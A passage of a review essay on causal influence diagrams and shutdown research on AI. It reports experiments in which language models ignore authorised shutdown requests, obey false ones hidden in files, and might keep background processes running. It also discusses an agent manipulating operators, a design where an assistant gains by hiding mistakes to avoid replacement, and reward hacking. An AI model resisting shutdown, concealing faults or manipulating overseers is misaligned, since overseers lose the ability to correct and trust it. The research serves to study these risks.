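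A CID would make it easier to see where Thornley and Thorstad disagree. Under Thornley's assumption, the attempt to tamper has no arrow of its own to the agent's utility. Thorstad's reply adds an information link from the request to the decision and lets utility depend on whether the agent disobeyed. We would still have to find out which diagram describes a real agent.

Diagrams help less with the other argument. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that explains its good behaviour in training, and show that most of these can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible because modern systems generalise from what they have learned. A diagram of the agent's task doesn't show how training generalises, so it can't settle this disagreement.

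In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues reported a large experiment on shutdown itself. They inserted a shutdown request into records of partly finished software tasks and asked a language model to respond. The model could check a signature to see whether an authorised operator had sent the request. Across 63,000 tests in total, the seven models failed to comply, on average, in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the second benchmark.

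This directly tests obedience, because inserting a request is an intervention on the instruction. But Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They cite Everitt's earlier work on off switches, but not the 2023 paper, which treats obedience and vigilance as separate conditions for this reason.

The experiment also raises the problem of false shutdown requests, which the 2023 definition leaves out. When the researchers removed the signature check, non-compliance on the second benchmark rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. In a separate test without the check, they hid false shutdown requests in files and data that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen never did. An agent that stops for anyone who asks is obedient by Carey and Everitt's definition,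 but an attacker could disable it.

The table shows how these works treat the three conditions.

| Work | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Core Safety Values* | secures it by ranking deference first | assumes it | assumes it |
| Hudson | secures it by transforming the goal | leaves it to the original goal | leaves it to the original goal |
| Conitzer | replaces it with a goal of shutting down | tries to avoid relying on it | asks for a quick shutdown with little effect on the world |
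| Biyani and colleagues | test it | don't test it | don't test it |

None of these later works supplies the theory of how to secure vigilance that Carey found missing in 2024.

### Why the theory led to few experiments

In his thesis, Carey aimed to clarify safety problems, enable further theory, and provide specifications that designers could use. He judged that he had succeeded in clarifying the problems and partly succeeded in providing usable specifications. Only a handful of researchers had tried to use the incentive concepts in practical experiments, and the thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

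He thinks one reason is that the methods need causal knowledge that designers often lack. To stop a recommender from gaining by manipulating its users, designers need to know either how the system represents the manipulation or how the users' preferences would change naturally. Most leading systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. The designers also have no guarantee that a safer system will perform as well as the one it replaces.

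Richens and Everitt's theorem offers some hope, because it implies that sufficiently adaptable agents must learn causal models. But Carey points out that an agent may store this knowledge across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it. He suggests looking for causal models inside advanced systems, as researchers had begun to do with chess and Othello programs, and finding ways to extract them.

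Even if this worked, it might not show how strong an incentive is. Measuring an incentive's strength depends on counterfactuals, and the theorem implies only that an agent knows what would happen after an intervention.

Carey and Everitt ran into another limitation when they studied shutdown. A response incentive doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey, so they had to specify the exact response they wanted. As a result, none of their three conditions is a graphical test. For shutdown, the causal model has proved more useful than the graphical tests for incentives, which were the programme's most distinctive results.

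Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shutdown. Carey and Everitt require all of an agent's subagents to stop too. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, from January 2024, calls their definition "stronger and more nuanced" but adopts a looser one. Hudson extends corrigibility to the agents that an agent creates, but initially assumes a given list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones. Biyani and colleagues count a model's reply that it is stopping as a shutdown, but note that this doesn't establish a lasting one. An agent that had already started a background process could pass their test and still fail Carey and Everitt's definition.

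Since 2023, Everitt and his colleagues have mostly worked on related questions. In 2024 they studied what adaptable agents must know about causes and how to measure goal-directedness. In 2025 they studied how fully language models use their abilities and how much anyone can predict from an agent's behaviour. This work could eventually help with the obstacles that Carey describes, since an analyst who knew an agent's goals and causal beliefs would not have to guess them when drawing a diagram. So far it hasn't produced a way to secure vigilance.

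### Clearer problems or safer systems?

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues hoped diagrams would make it easy to compare safety proposals and see their assumptions. There is good evidence that this worked for researchers. Reber, a forum commenter, recalls gaining "a lot of clarity" about AI safety from their paper, and recommends it even to people without much training in causality. Carey's best example is Farquhar and colleagues' work on path-specific objectives, which brought together worries and remedies that researchers had treated separately.

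The diagrams can also expose a problem in a new design. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, from November 2026, describes the 2021 graphical tests as a way to analyse existing incentives, and sets out to create new ones. It proposes that a personal AI assistant's future resources should depend on its past performance, and that the assistant should value continuing in its role. If the assistant values continuing at 45, and hiding a mistake would cut its chance of being replaced by 10 percentage points, then hiding the mistake is worth 4.5 to the assistant. The paper recognises that a design like this has to limit the incentive for self-preservation. A CID shows the source of that incentive, which is a path from the assistant's report, through the owner's review, to the value of continuing.

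Sceptics can reply that people working on corrigibility already knew all of this. Soares and colleagues listed their criteria for corrigibility in 2015, and utility indifference, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the idea of judging the future by the present reward function also predate the diagrams that now classify them. The measures that have most clearly improved how language models respond to shutdown requests are simple. The signature check, which didn't require a causal diagram to devise, was associated with a fall in Kimi K3's non-compliance from 29.1% to 3.9% on the second benchmark.

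Critics on AI safety forums have also doubted that the analysis could ever provide assurance, because it misses some incentives. For example, one system might learn to predict the world while another earns reward according to those predictions. Together they could have an incentive to manipulate the world, and that incentive would be hard to see in a diagram of either system alone. Later work on games and on identifying agents has partly answered this objection, but the graphical tests for incentives still apply mainly to a single agent.

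The sceptics are right that there is little evidence that CIDs have made any deployed system safer. MONA is the strongest counterexample, because its developers used the control incentive test to analyse a training method that reduced reward hacking. But MONA doesn't address shutdown, and its developers could have trained the same models without the test. The sceptics go too far, though, when they say the framework merely restates old problems. Soares and colleagues' list didn't show that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that a person benefits, and the proof in *Core Safety Values* depends on that result.

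Biyani and colleagues propose experiments in which an agent can influence whether a shutdown request is sent, for example by tampering with the shutdown mechanism. These experiments could show whether the distinction between obedience and vigilance is also useful to testers. Carey and Everitt's model already includes a decision before the human gives the instruction. Testers could use the model to check whether the agent conceals a fault or misleads its operator, as well as whether it stops when told to.
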